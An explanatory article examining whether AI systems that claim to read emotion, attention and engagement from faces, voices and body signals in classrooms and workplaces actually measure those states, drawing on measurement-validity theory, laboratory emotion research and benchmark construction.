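# Do AI systems that read attention and emotion in schools and workplaces measure what they claim?

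## What the systems claim to read and how such a claim is tested

Emotion recognition software assigns an emotional state to a person based on the face, voice, body signals, behavior or text. Attention detection and engagement detection work similarly, but estimate whether a person is paying attention or how involved the person is in a task. Researchers have built such systems for classrooms and online courses, and companies sell them for video meetings, driver monitoring and market research. The output is usually a number or category labeled with a state, such as engaged, stressed or confused. No one can check that output against a direct measurement of the state, as one can check a bathroom scale against a known weight, so whether the systems measure what they claim has to be judged from indirect evidence.

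### How a webcam arrives at 62 percent

Suppose a webcam tool reports that a student is 62 percent engaged. Sharma, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Student Engagement Detection Using Emotion Analysis, Eye Tracking and Head Movement*, described a prototype that produces numbers of this kind with nothing more than a laptop's built-in camera. In each video frame, software finds the face and crops the region around the eyes. A neural network sorts that region into "focused" or "distracted", and "distracted" sets the score to zero. For a focused student, a second network picks one of seven facial expressions, with a confidence for its choice. The tool then computes

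*concentration index = confidence in the dominant expression × weight of that expression*

The weight is 0.9 for a neutral face, 0.6 for a happy one, 0.3 for a sad or scared one, 0.25 for an angry one and 0.2 for a disgusted one. If the network is 69 percent confident that a face is neutral, the index is 0.69 × 0.9, or about 62 percent. A student who smiles through the whole lecture can never score above 60 percent, however closely she follows it. A focused student who scores 50 percent or more counts as "very engaged". When the score drops below a preset threshold, the system can alert the teacher or the student.

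The 62 is a classifier's confidence about a facial expression, scaled by a weight. It does not mean that the student paid attention 62 percent of the time. The weights came from a small side experiment in which thirty students watched a video and took a ten-question quiz. The researchers grouped the students by the expression each had shown most and used each group's average quiz score as the weight for that expression. The seven groups averaged about four students each.

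Other systems follow the same general steps, which Booth, Bosch and D'Mello (2023) lay out in *Engagement Detection and Its Applications in Learning*. The input comes from a camera, a microphone, a wristband or just the log of clicks on a course website. Software then extracts features from this raw signal. For a face, these are typically head pose, gaze direction and action units, which are the facial movements coded in the Facial Action Coding System, such as a raised lip corner. For a voice, they include pitch and loudness. *AFFDEX 2.0* (Bishay, Preston and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial toolkit from Affectiva that estimates head pose and action units and also outputs basic emotions, confusion and an "attention" metric. Some recent work replaces the separate feature extractor with a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that takes images and text. *Vision Large Language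 Models Are Good Noise Handlers in Engagement Analysis* (2025) uses questions such as whether the student often glances away from the screen, yawns or leans forward.

Next, developers train a model on reference labels, the answers they also use later to score it. According to Booth and colleagues, a label can come from an observer who watches the learner, from the learner's own report, or from an experimenter who sets up a condition, such as a distraction, and assumes it had its effect. The source of the labels is easy to overlook in a finished product. *EduGage* (Leng, Eyal and colleagues, 2026) compares eight engagement and attention datasets. The three that rely mainly on video (DAiSEE, EngageWild and CMOSE) all use labels from outside raters.

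The trained model scores new people, and someone then acts on the scores. *Can LLMs Reason About Attention?* (2026) describes a pilot in which instructors get a dashboard with a timeline of each student's posture and visual focus. The company Read AI makes software that scores video meetings and displays falling engagement during the meeting as a signal to participants to refocus.

### What the person feels, shows and seems to feel

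The word "annoyed" on a dashboard could refer to three different things. Felt emotion is what the person experiences, which usually can be learned only from the person's own report. Displayed expression is what the face, voice or body visibly does. Perceived emotion is what an observer thinks the person feels. If a customer is furious with a support line but types courteous sentences, neither the display nor the observer's impression matches the felt emotion. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of simulated customer-service chats, reports such mismatches, with an 11.7 percent overlap between the messages that participants tagged as annoyed and those that outside annotators tagged as neutral.

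Observers can also agree with one another and still differ from the person's own account. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, asked people to label the emotions in their own social media posts, then had three readers per post infer those labels. They measured agreement with F1, which combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of real cases found. Readers scored 0.57 against each other and 0.47 against the people who wrote the posts. For joy, the scores were 0.82 and 0.58. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) reports that writers and annotators still disagree after 28 emotions are merged into seven broad groups, so confusion between near-synonyms cannot explain all of the mismatch. Both studies concern posts and text, not live faces, and the size of the gap may well differ for a webcam.

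A model trained on observers' labels inherits the gap. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, trained speech models on listeners' labels and tested them on monologues whose speakers had rated their own state. On how calm or excited the speakers were, the audio model agreed with outside listeners at 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With the speakers themselves it agreed at 0.03. On how negative or positive they felt, most of the models reached roughly 0.3 with the speakers. The recordings were the same in both comparisons, but the listeners had rated short segments and the speakers whole monologues, so part of the drop could come from that difference. When the researchers compared the model's score for each segment with the speaker's overall rating, agreement on how calm or excited the speakers were was still close to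 zero. (How dependably feelings show in the face at all is a separate dispute, and a long one.)

### Looking, attending and being engaged

Attention raises a similar problem, because where a person's eyes point does not always show what their mind is working on. *I Cannot See Students Focusing on My Presentation; Are They Following Me?* (2022) gives two examples from online classes: a student scrolling through social media has her eyes on the screen, and one busy with something useful to the lesson may be looking elsewhere. Mind wandering, a shift of attention to unrelated thoughts, is a harder case. The eyes often stay on the task, so the student can look exactly like one who is paying attention.

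Engagement is a broader concept, which researchers usually divide into a behavioral part (participation, persistence, effort), an emotional part (interest, liking) and a cognitive part (mental effort and strategy). Booth and colleagues add that engagement depends on the task and on the timescale, from seconds to years. They also say that confusion and frustration are part of complex learning, so an unhappy face is weak evidence of disengagement.

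Leng and colleagues interrupted 16 students about once a minute during lecture videos and asked them to rate how difficult it had been to pay attention. The researchers distinguished these ratings from engagement, since a student absorbed in demanding material may struggle to keep up, while someone who is not very involved may find it easy to pay attention. Even so, the prompt on the students' screens used the broader term and read "Report engagement now".

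A similar distinction applies to emotion and mood. An emotion is a fairly brief reaction to something in particular, while a mood can last for hours or days and need not be about anything. An employee who has been low all week may laugh at a colleague's joke on Thursday. Software that labels that moment "happy" could be correct, but a manager would be wrong to take the label as a sign that the employee's morale was good that week.

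### Constructs and their stand-ins

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) offers a framework for problems like these, called measurement modeling, which it brings into computer science from the quantitative social sciences. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness or, here, engagement. It has to be inferred from things that can be observed, and the rule for doing so is its operationalization. Every such rule contains assumptions, and where they fail, the score does not match the construct. Jacobs and Wallach trace many of the known harms of automated scoring to such mismatches.

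One of their examples comes from American health care, where risk models select patients for extra support. The construct was the patient's need for care, and the operationalization was the cost of care. Cost works as a proxy (a measurable sign that stands in for the construct) only if equally sick people have equal costs. Black patients with the same needs had much lower past costs because they had less access to care. They made up only 18 percent of the patients one model selected, and flawless arithmetic would not have changed that result.

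For the webcam tool, the construct is engagement and the operationalization is an expression confidence multiplied by a weight. Anything that changes the score without changing engagement, or the reverse, is a mismatch. Averaging over many frames does not remove a consistent mismatch. Jacobs and Wallach write a single measurement as the true value plus an error, ĥ = h + ε. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average approaches h as the number of measurements grows. If glasses shift every frame's score in the same direction, the average becomes stable but remains wrong.

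Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, describe "measurement by renaming", in which researchers compute a convenient quantity and name it after a construct without checking that the two correspond. Their examples come from text analysis, but some engagement products do this too. *AI-Driven Emotion Recognition 101*, a page by Affectiva on the site of iMotions, which sells research software, defines engagement as a weighted sum of facial movements, from brow raises to smiles, and gives "Expressiveness" as another word for it. This clearly defines how much a face moves, but whether people whose faces move more are more engaged has to be tested.

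### Reliability and five kinds of validity

A score is reliable if similar inputs give similar outputs. The usual check, test-retest reliability, repeats the measurement while the construct stays the same. Jacobs and Wallach cite an experienced New York teacher whose effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. The webcam tool would pass if a student who followed two similar lectures equally well got about the same index both times. Goyal, Shah and Rao (2026), in *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition*, ran such a check on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and got the same engagement rating in all three runs for only 68 percent of the images. Their settings let the model's answers vary at random, and newer models may be steadier, but a teacher with a single reading could not detect the inconsistency.

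Construct validity is how well a score reflects the construct it is named after, rather than something else. Jacobs and Wallach say that it is always a matter of degree and that there are several kinds of evidence for it.

A measure has content validity if it covers all of the construct and nothing else. The webcam tool uses eyes and facial expressions, which relate to the behavioral and emotional parts of engagement, but it leaves out mental effort.

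Convergent validity is agreement with other validated measures of the same construct. The webcam index should rise and fall with a sound engagement questionnaire and, ideally, agree somewhat with rival products, though there is reason to doubt that it would. The prototype of Sharma and colleagues gives its highest weight to a motionless neutral face, which should score close to zero on Affectiva's measure. Read AI rates anything under 70 as "Poor", so a 62 that another system labels "very engaged" would be a poor score on Read AI's scale. Read AI also leaves facial data out of its overall score for users in the EU and the UK, so the score is calculated differently there than elsewhere. Agreement between two products would be weak evidence of validity if both relied on the same untested proxy.

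A measure has discriminant validity if it does not track things it should be independent of. The webcam index should not change because a student puts on glasses, rests her chin on her hand or has a naturally serious face. Sharma and colleagues found that glasses and hands interfered with it. Goyal and colleagues found a related problem in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Its internal representations of webcam frames clustered by student, and each cluster mixed all levels of engagement.

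A score has predictive validity if it forecasts related outcomes that were not used to calculate it. If the webcam index has this validity, students with a higher index should learn more from the lecture. Of the fifteen students in the prototype's test, one averaged 62.0 on the index and answered all five quiz questions correctly. Another averaged 60.8 and got two right, and a third, who wore glasses, averaged 35.8 and got four right. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the students who did best on the quiz also had higher indexes. Their published figures give a correlation of about 0.44, which is too weak to rule out chance in a group this small. Excluding the student with glasses raises it to about 0.65, which mainly shows that fifteen students are too few to settle the question.

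Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the score. If the webcam alert leads a teacher to interrupt students who were thinking, or leads students to perform for the camera, either effect counts against the tool.

Booth and colleagues found that, as of 2023, work on engagement models had focused almost entirely on accuracy against self-reports or observers' labels, which is one form of convergent validity. They found little to no evidence of discriminant validity, and only a handful of studies that linked automated scores to outcomes such as learning gains or college enrollment.

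### Four links from a state to a decision

Every such product depends on four inferences. The person's attention or emotion has to produce an outward sign, the software has to detect that sign as a feature, the feature has to support the label the software assigns, and the label has to justify the action someone takes in response.

| Link | How it can break for the webcam tool | Evidence that tests it |
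|---|---|---|
| State to display | A student thinks hard behind a blank face | Laboratory studies that induce a state, or ask about it, and record face, voice and body |
| Display to detected feature | A hand, glasses or poor light hides the face | Comparison with trained human coders or precise eye trackers |
| Feature to label | A neutral expression counts as concentration | Accuracy tests against reference labels, checks against self-reports, comparisons between groups |
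| Label to justified action | An alert interrupts a student who was following | Trials with a comparison group, records of real use |

Detection fails often enough to matter. *Attention-Guided Dual-Stream Learning for Group Engagement Recognition* (2026) notes that earlier systems built on action units, head pose and gaze depend heavily on a frontal view, stable light and a sharp image of the face. *From Learning Management System to Affective Tutoring system* (2023) tried facial analysis on 89 students during a graded quiz, but technical problems left usable data for only 56.

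The claim fails if any one link breaks. Detecting smiles perfectly is no help if smiling has nothing to do with interest in the lesson. A system can score very well against observers' labels even when the link from state to display is broken, because the observers saw only the display. Comparisons with self-reports or later learning are more demanding because they test the first three links at once, but a poor result does not show which link failed. Even if the webcam index did forecast quiz scores, it might do so for reasons unrelated to engagement. The school would then have a predictor of quiz scores mislabelled as a measure of engagement, which might be useful for some purposes, but hardly for telling a student that she was not paying attention.

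## Laboratory studies of whether feelings show in the face, voice and body

A camera can detect a feeling only if the feeling visibly changes the person. Psychologists have studied this link for decades, mostly without AI, by making people happy, sad or angry in a laboratory and recording their faces. Researchers on opposing sides now cite similar figures for the strength of the link, but they still disagree about why it isn't stronger and what conclusions it supports.

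### Three accounts of what a facial expression is

The best-known account is the basic-emotion view of the American psychologist Paul Ekman. It holds that a few emotions, usually listed as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, evolved and that each has its own typical facial expression. Ekman describes the angry face as having lowered, drawn-together brows, raised upper eyelids and tightened lips. As Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) explain in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, the view requires only that people scowl often enough when angry, and rarely enough otherwise, for an observer to infer anger from a scowl with high confidence. Basic-emotion theorists attribute the exceptions to separate processes, such as suppressing an expression or following display rules, the social norms about which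 feelings one may show to whom.

Ekman's successors have loosened the theory considerably. In a written *Debate* (2015) between the rival camps, the psychologists Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro listed about twenty emotions under active study and dropped the word "basic". They argued that an emotion shows in a sequence of signals from face, gaze, voice, head, posture and touch, and that some emotions have no distinct facial expression. People can communicate gratitude by a brief touch, for instance, but studies had found no facial or vocal display for it. A smile signals pride only when the head is also tilted back and the posture expanded.

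Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University, holds the theory of constructed emotion. On this theory, the brain continually uses past experience to interpret signals from the body and surroundings, which helps it regulate energy and plan action. A moment of anger is one product of that process. *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields* (Barrett and Lida) distinguishes categories whose members look alike from categories whose members share only a function, such as food. A grasshopper is food in one situation and a pest in another. Moments of anger can likewise share a meaning without sharing a facial expression or heart rate. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) opens with a photograph of Serena Williams, who seems to be screaming in terror but has just beaten her sister at the 2008 U.S. Open.

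The behavioral ecology view, which Alan Fridlund defended in the same debate, treats facial displays as moves in a social exchange. In this view, a smile is an affiliative display because it makes friendly contact more likely in certain situations. Fridlund does not accept that faces convey happiness, because he knows of no scientific method for confirming whether happiness is present.

All three accounts expect faces to vary, so variation alone cannot show which is right, but they have different implications for software. If Keltner and Cordaro are right, adding voice, gaze and posture to a face reader should improve it considerably. If Barrett is right, these extra channels will help only a limited amount unless the software also accounts for the situation. On Fridlund's view, "happy" is the wrong kind of label for a smile, so better cameras will not fix a product that uses it.

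### Inducing a feeling and coding the face

In a typical experiment, a volunteer watches a short film clip, looks at a photograph or reads a one-sentence story meant to produce an emotion such as sadness. Researchers record the volunteer's face and use a questionnaire to check whether the volunteer felt the emotion. Trained coders then mark which action units (individual facial movements) appear in the recording. Finally, the researchers measure how well the emotion predicts the expected combination of movements. For happiness, that combination is raised cheeks and raised lip corners, known as a Duchenne smile.

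*More than just smiling* (Manokara, Teulings and colleagues, 2026) estimates that coding five seconds of video takes 30 to 45 minutes, which helps explain why many of these studies are small. Electrodes on the skin can detect muscle contractions too faint to see, but people tolerate wearing only a few at a time.

The weaker half of the design is the measurement of emotion. Researchers usually rely on self-reports, which are imperfect because people can be in an emotional state without noticing it, and some have great difficulty putting feelings into words. No better standard exists to check the reports against, because no bodily or brain measure reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. Some experimenters don't collect reports and assume that a sad clip made everyone sad.

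Critics also object that a film clip is a poor substitute for real danger or a real insult. Keltner and Cordaro make this point about fear and anger in particular. The objection is fair if the question is how people look when they run from an attacker, but classrooms and offices mostly produce mild feelings in seated people, and a laboratory seems a reasonable model of that.

### The 2019 review

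Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues reviewed this literature for the six classic emotions in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They asked whether people make the expected face when they feel the emotion (reliability), whether they make it only then (specificity), and whether the pattern holds across situations and cultures (generalizability).

To assess reliability, the reviewers used a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, that covered 76 studies and 4,487 participants. The expected face appeared in an average of 22 percent of emotional episodes, with a range of 11 to 35 percent for single emotions. Under the criteria they adopted, 20 to 39 percent is weak evidence and strong evidence begins at 70 percent. The average correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measure of emotion was .31, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

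Specificity was largely unknown, since most of the studies never reported how often the expected face appeared without the emotion. Software that infers emotion from the face needs this figure. Suppose an office worker is angry in 50 of 1,000 observed moments and scowls in 30 percent of those, which makes 15 angry scowls. If she also scowls in 4 percent of the other 950 moments, because she is concentrating or the sun is in her eyes, that adds 38 more. Only 15 of her 53 scowls, or 28 percent, then come from anger. The 4 percent is invented, and few studies report a real figure.

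Smiles show the same difficulty. People can produce a Duchenne smile deliberately when they are not happy. Barrett and colleagues also describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study and 25 of 119 in the other gave a Duchenne smile, and all eight in the smaller study were interacting with someone at the time. Facing an audience predicted the smile better than a fighter's reported happiness did, as one would expect from Fridlund's theory.

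When they assessed generalizability, the reviewers found no study that had measured spontaneous facial movement during emotion in a small, remote society. They concluded that the proposed expressions are not reliable or specific enough to justify inferring a person's emotional state from them. They also concluded that the meaning of a facial movement probably depends far more on context than most people assume.

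These six emotions are also the best studied. A database search that combined "facial expression" with their names returned more than 700 entries, while a similar search with seven other states, including interest, returned fewer than 70. So there is much less laboratory evidence, favorable or unfavorable, about the states that schools care about most.

### How often angry people scowl

How often people scowl when angry is a widely repeated finding from this work, but the figure varies by source. The Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, which announced the 2019 review, quotes Barrett as saying that they do so "approximately 25% of the time". Barrett's opinion article for Scientific American, *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, gives about 35 percent, citing meta-analyses she does not name. Northeastern University's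 *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30 percent.

Part of the difference probably comes from what counts as a scowl. The 35 percent figure includes people who made only some of the movements, while the 25 percent figure has no such qualification. Both fall within the 11 to 35 percent that the review reports for single emotions. By any of the three figures, people do not scowl in most episodes of anger. None should be taken as a fixed human rate, since each is an average over a modest number of experiments that induced anger in different ways and coded faces by different rules.

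### One correlation, two verdicts

The sharpest dispute over these numbers began when Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, published three new meta-analyses. The strictest counted only complete expressions that coders had scored with the Facial Action Coding System, and the average effect size for co-occurrence of emotion and face was .13. When partial expressions and other coding systems also counted, it rose to .23. The average correlation between the intensity of the reported emotion and the intensity of the expression was .30. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signal". (The same two researchers had produced the pooled figures in the 2019 review, so the two sets of results are not independent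 confirmation of each other.)

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, looked at the same numbers and drew the opposite conclusion. They calculated that the association is up to one and a half times as strong as a typical finding in social psychology, and stronger than 76 percent of the pooled results from earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. They also argued that some of the exclusions had made the association look weaker than it is. For example, the main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement and studies that compared the same person at different moments.

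In *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression*, Reisenzein and colleagues (2013) reviewed laboratory experiments and found that smiling is closely linked to amusement, but only weakly or moderately linked to other positive emotions. Counting amusement as happiness therefore includes the strongest link between emotion and expression in the field. That may be reasonable for a theory of expression, but a manager who reads "happy" on a dashboard would like to know whether the team is content, and a link that is strong mainly when people are amused does not help much with that.

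There is little disagreement about the basic size of the effect. Even Keltner and Cordaro, who defend the revised basic-emotion view, put the usual correlation between the relevant muscle movements and reported feeling at .25 to .40. A correlation of .30 is solid by the standard of Witkower and colleagues, who ask whether a relationship exists and how it compares with others in psychology, but poor by the standard of Durán and Fernández-Dols, who ask whether the expected signal accompanies an emotion.

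### What a correlation of .30 means for one person

Suppose that feeling and expression both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) and correlate at *r*. Take someone whose expression is stronger than the median, so that half of all people show less. The probability that this person's feeling is also above the median is

*P* = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

If smiling and happiness were uncorrelated, 50 percent of people with an above-median smile would also be happier than the median. With *r* = .30, the figure is 59.7 percent. Software that called everyone with an above-median smile "happier than most" would therefore be wrong about roughly four in ten of them, even if it measured smiles as well as the researchers did.

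Higher correlations raise the probability slowly. At .45, the highest for any single emotion in the 2019 review, it is 65 percent, and reaching 90 percent would require a correlation of about .95. More extreme faces are somewhat more informative. When *r* is .30, someone whose expression is two standard deviations above average (in the top 2 or 3 percent) has an above-median feeling about 74 percent of the time. The face adds very little to a guess of exactly how strong a feeling is, reducing the typical error by less than 5 percent.

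A defender of emotion recognition has two reasonable replies to this arithmetic. The first is that noisy measurement lowers correlations. If self-reports had a reliability of .7 and face coding one of .8 (plausible figures, chosen for illustration), an observed correlation of .30 would correspond to a true one of about .40, and the 60 percent would rise to 63 percent.

The other reply is stronger. Many of these correlations compare different people, and some people move their faces more than others regardless of what they feel. Software that learned one person's habits and measured only changes from them might do better than software that compares everyone on the same scale. Witkower and colleagues' criticism that within-person designs were excluded therefore deserves attention. But the webcam prototype of Sharma and colleagues applies the same expression weights and cut-offs to every student,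 so it would not benefit from within-person comparison.

### Newer studies of spontaneous faces

Manokara and colleagues looked for distinctive facial expressions of 22 positive emotions. They asked 163 Dutch speakers, each alone in a room, to tell a camera about occasions when they had felt each emotion. The participants then picked the few seconds in which they thought they had shown that emotion most strongly, which improved the chance of finding a distinctive expression. Software coded the clips, and the researchers analysed only the ten facial actions on which the software agreed acceptably with a human coder.

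Eight of the emotions, including amusement and elation, came with more smiling than the set as a whole. Nine others had a different characteristic movement, such as raised brows for hope. The remaining five, including admiration, awe and being moved, had no characteristic movement that the analysis could detect. These differences go against the idea that all pleasant feelings produce the same facial expression.

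The differences are also small. A raised chin was characteristic of determination and occurred in 74 percent of determination clips, but it was only 4 percent more likely there than across all the emotions. Interest was characterized by turning the head to one side, possibly because people break eye contact to think. A system that counts a turned head as distraction would therefore give interested people lower attention scores. The participants were talking about their memories rather than following a lesson, so the finding may not carry over to a classroom.

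Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, studied 148 Korean adults who watched neutral clips and clips chosen to produce joy, anxiety or sadness. Software scored their faces for positive and negative expression, and the participants rated their feelings after each half of the session. People who reported more joy showed more positive expression, with a correlation of .43. The correlation was .28 for anxiety and .14 for sadness, and the sadness correlation is too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

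The sad clips did make people sad, with participants giving their own sadness a median rating of 7.3 on a scale from 0 to 9. Yet the software's median score for negative expression was 0.18 during the sad clips, barely above the 0.17 during the neutral ones. Choi and colleagues suggest that passive viewing produces little facial movement and that stronger or more personal material might produce more. That could well be true, but an unhappy student in front of a laptop is also sitting still and looking at a screen. The joy figure may partly reflect amusement, since some of the clips came from comedy shows.

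Larger datasets give some support to the view that feelings show in the face. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) analyzed 45,231 videos of people reacting to emotional material in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate the experiences people reported. Faces may well carry more information than the six classic expressions capture. But finding these dimensions across tens of thousands of videos doesn't show that a single video can be read correctly.

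### Why posed faces give a rosier picture

Much of the scientific support for the idea that faces reveal feelings comes from experiments with posed expressions. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) separate three questions that researchers have often treated as one: whether a feeling shows in the face, whether observers can tell from a face what someone feels, and what observers see in a face regardless of the feeling behind it. Posed faces can help answer only the third question, because the person posing doesn't feel the emotion shown. Even so, four sources of mostly posed pictures supplied the faces for two-thirds of the facial-perception studies in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020.

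Posed and felt facial expressions use partly different nerve pathways. Some patients with brain damage can smile on request but not in response to something pleasant, while others have the reverse problem.

People seem to share a clear idea of what a frightened or surprised face looks like but mostly fail to make that face when they are frightened or surprised. Barrett and colleagues compare two studies in which participants posed the faces they believed they make, one with students from Canada and Gabon and the other with students from five countries in Asia and North America. Their poses agreed well for anger, fear and surprise. During emotional episodes, though, fear was the one emotion whose expected face appeared no more often than chance in the first version of the pooled data, and surprise had the weakest link to its expected face in the 2021 meta-analyses.

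Facial expressions are less uniform even when they are acted, if the acting is good. Le Mau and colleagues analyzed 604 photographs of professional actors portraying detailed scenarios, such as a biker walking out of a bar just as a Porsche backs into his motorcycle. The actors used the expected faces with moderate consistency for fear, happiness and surprise, and less consistently for the other ten emotions.

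Most experiments on recognizing emotions have a further weakness: they make participants choose from a short list of answers. According to Barrett's 2022 article, 95 percent of the studies in a major meta-analysis used such a list. Participants from Western countries chose the expected answer about 85 percent of the time, while those from cultures less similar to the United States did so 72 percent of the time. Someone who has to choose among six emotion words cannot answer that the person in the picture is concentrating or has a stomach ache. Answers vary much more when people can respond freely. Observers also read posed and spontaneous faces differently, as Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025) report in *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions*.

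A high score on a set of posed pictures therefore shows that people or software can recognize the conventional facial expression for each emotion. The test doesn't measure whether anyone in the pictures felt anything.

### Heartbeat, sweat and voice

Some products use a wristband instead of reading the face. It measures signals such as heart rate or skin conductance (a sign of sweating). People cannot easily fake these signals, and human judgment is needed only to interpret them. Siegel and colleagues (2018) pooled 202 laboratory studies of how the autonomic nervous system, which controls heartbeat, breathing and sweating, responds during induced emotions. They tested whether each emotion has its own bodily "fingerprint" or whether the body's response during the same emotion varies with the situation.

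Barrett and colleagues, who consider this the most comprehensive study of its kind, report that it found no reliable relationship, even a probabilistic one, between an emotion and a specific set of bodily changes. In anger, skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same, and it also rises in many other emotional states. Individual studies often find a pattern that separates, say, anger from fear, but the next study tends to find a different one. Barrett co-wrote both publications and is a party to the theoretical dispute, but her opponents could check the finding that the patterns fail to repeat. A wristband may therefore detect a change in the body without showing whether the wearer is afraid, excited or climbing stairs.

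There is less evidence on whether the voice shows felt emotion. Barrett asserts in Scientific American that voices vary as much as faces do, but gives no figures. Keltner and Cordaro point to awe, which has a vocal pattern that listeners in different parts of the world readily recognize, but such recognition is evidence about perceived emotion. The monologue study by El-Tawil and colleagues used the speakers' own ratings, and the audio model's agreement with them on how calm or excited people were fell almost to zero.

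Combining face, voice and body could work better than any one of them. Keltner and Cordaro expect context to matter less when observers have several signals to judge by, and they call the size of that improvement an empirical question.

### From group averages to a verdict on one person

A weak signal can be good enough for comparing groups but not individuals. Suppose a company shows two advertisements to 500 people each, and the first audience is happier by half a standard deviation. If the correlation between feeling and expression is .30, the first audience will smile more by 0.15 standard deviations on average. With groups of this size, individual differences largely cancel out, and the happier audience will have the higher average in about 99 of 100 such comparisons. But if we compare one person from each audience, the one from the happier audience will have the stronger smile only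 about 54 percent of the time.

A product can therefore achieve a highly statistically significant result in a validation study and still be close to useless for judging individuals. A market researcher can defensibly use facial coding to find out which advertisement amused people more, because the responses are averaged over many viewers. That averaging doesn't help a teacher who wants to know whether one particular student is sad.

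Averages can also mislead if the groups being compared differ in something other than feeling. In the Korean study, women showed stronger positive expressions than men during the joyful clips, although their joy ratings were not significantly higher. The results for the judo winners suggest that an audience sitting together might smile more than people watching alone at home. Neither a larger sample nor averaging many readings of one person removes this kind of error.

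One response is to give people the final say on what they feel, a principle sometimes called affective sovereignty. Software could then offer a guess that the person could reject. The laboratory evidence gives this some support, since for any one person a self-report is usually better evidence of a feeling than a facial expression that correlates with it at .30.

But the principle is too strong as a rule for settling what someone feels. People sometimes misjudge their own emotions or lack words for them, so a report can be the best available evidence and still be wrong. An employee who has to correct a reading of "resentful" in front of her manager is also under pressure to give the convenient answer, and an employee who never learns that the software has scored her can't use a right to object. The principle is also harder to apply to attention and alertness than to feelings. A driver who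 is falling asleep may sincerely believe that he is wide awake, and in that case the alarm should probably overrule his opinion.

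## Accuracy tests of emotion recognition software

Developers usually support emotion recognition software with an accuracy figure, sometimes a high one, such as the 88 percent scored by one commercial face reader. Most accuracy tests compare the software's readings with the judgments of people who look at the face, not with the person's own feelings. Software can therefore score well even if, as the laboratory studies suggest, a face is a poor guide to what any one person feels.

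### How a benchmark is built

Researchers compare emotion recognition systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of examples with reference labels. To build one for facial expressions, they collect photographs or short clips and show each to several annotators, who pick from a list of emotions, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and neutral. The emotion that most annotators pick becomes the correct answer. Developers train a system on one part of the collection and test it on the rest. Accuracy is the share of test examples on which the system's label matches the annotators' label.

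A majority label does not show how much the annotators disagreed. For *EMONET-FACE*, Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2025) recruited psychology experts to rate 2,500 faces for 40 emotions and related states, with four raters per face. Their agreement averaged 0.19 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The raters agreed fairly well about elation (0.58) but no better than chance about interest and concentration, which a teacher would particularly like to detect.

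Schuhmann and colleagues tested their model on 2,500 pictures that image generators had produced from written descriptions, such as an elderly woman who seems triumphant. They report that the model performs at the level of human experts, meaning that its ratings agree with the experts' about as well as the experts agree with one another. This is a legitimate result about perceived emotion, but nobody in the pictures felt anything, so a system can do well on this kind of test when there is no felt emotion to detect.

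In Bagdon and colleagues' study of social media posts, the majority label of three readers matched the writers' own labels with an F1 score of 0.48. A model that reproduced the readers' majority label for every post would therefore score 1.00 on a conventional benchmark, which treats readers' labels as correct, but 0.48 against the writers' labels.

The ceiling is even lower for the monologues that El-Tawil and colleagues used. Agreement between listeners' average ratings and the speakers' own was 0.35 for how negative or positive the speakers felt, and −0.18 for how calm or excited they were. Software that matched the listeners' average ratings perfectly would get the same two scores. Agreement was much higher (0.78 and 0.56) in a set of acted conversations, but those speakers rated themselves after watching their own recordings, which put them partly in the position of observers.

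### From posed faces to spontaneous ones

An older version of FaceReader, a program from the company Noldus, was 88 percent accurate on two standard picture sets in which people display emotions clearly. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* (Shepelenko, Kosonogov and Shestakova, 2026) reviews this result along with many other earlier ones. It reports that such software is less accurate on film scenes and spontaneous reactions, and labels too many of those faces neutral. The software recognizes happiness best and is much less reliable for fear.

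Kim, Bian and Krumhuber (2025), in *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases*, report that accuracy on spontaneous expressions is usually 50 to 70 percent for automated tools and 15 to 65 percent for human observers. With six emotions to choose from, guessing would give about 17 percent. The two ranges come from different studies with different material, so they do not show that software is more accurate than people. People also find these expressions hard to read, which is a problem for any benchmark whose correct answers come from human judgments.

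Even the expressions in the spontaneous databases may be easier to recognize than those in daily life. The databases' makers mostly provoked reactions with film clips, and some added jokes, sudden noises or unpleasant smells. Several left out anger or fear, probably because these are hard to provoke in a laboratory. Tests on those databases can't show how well a tool recognizes the missing emotions.

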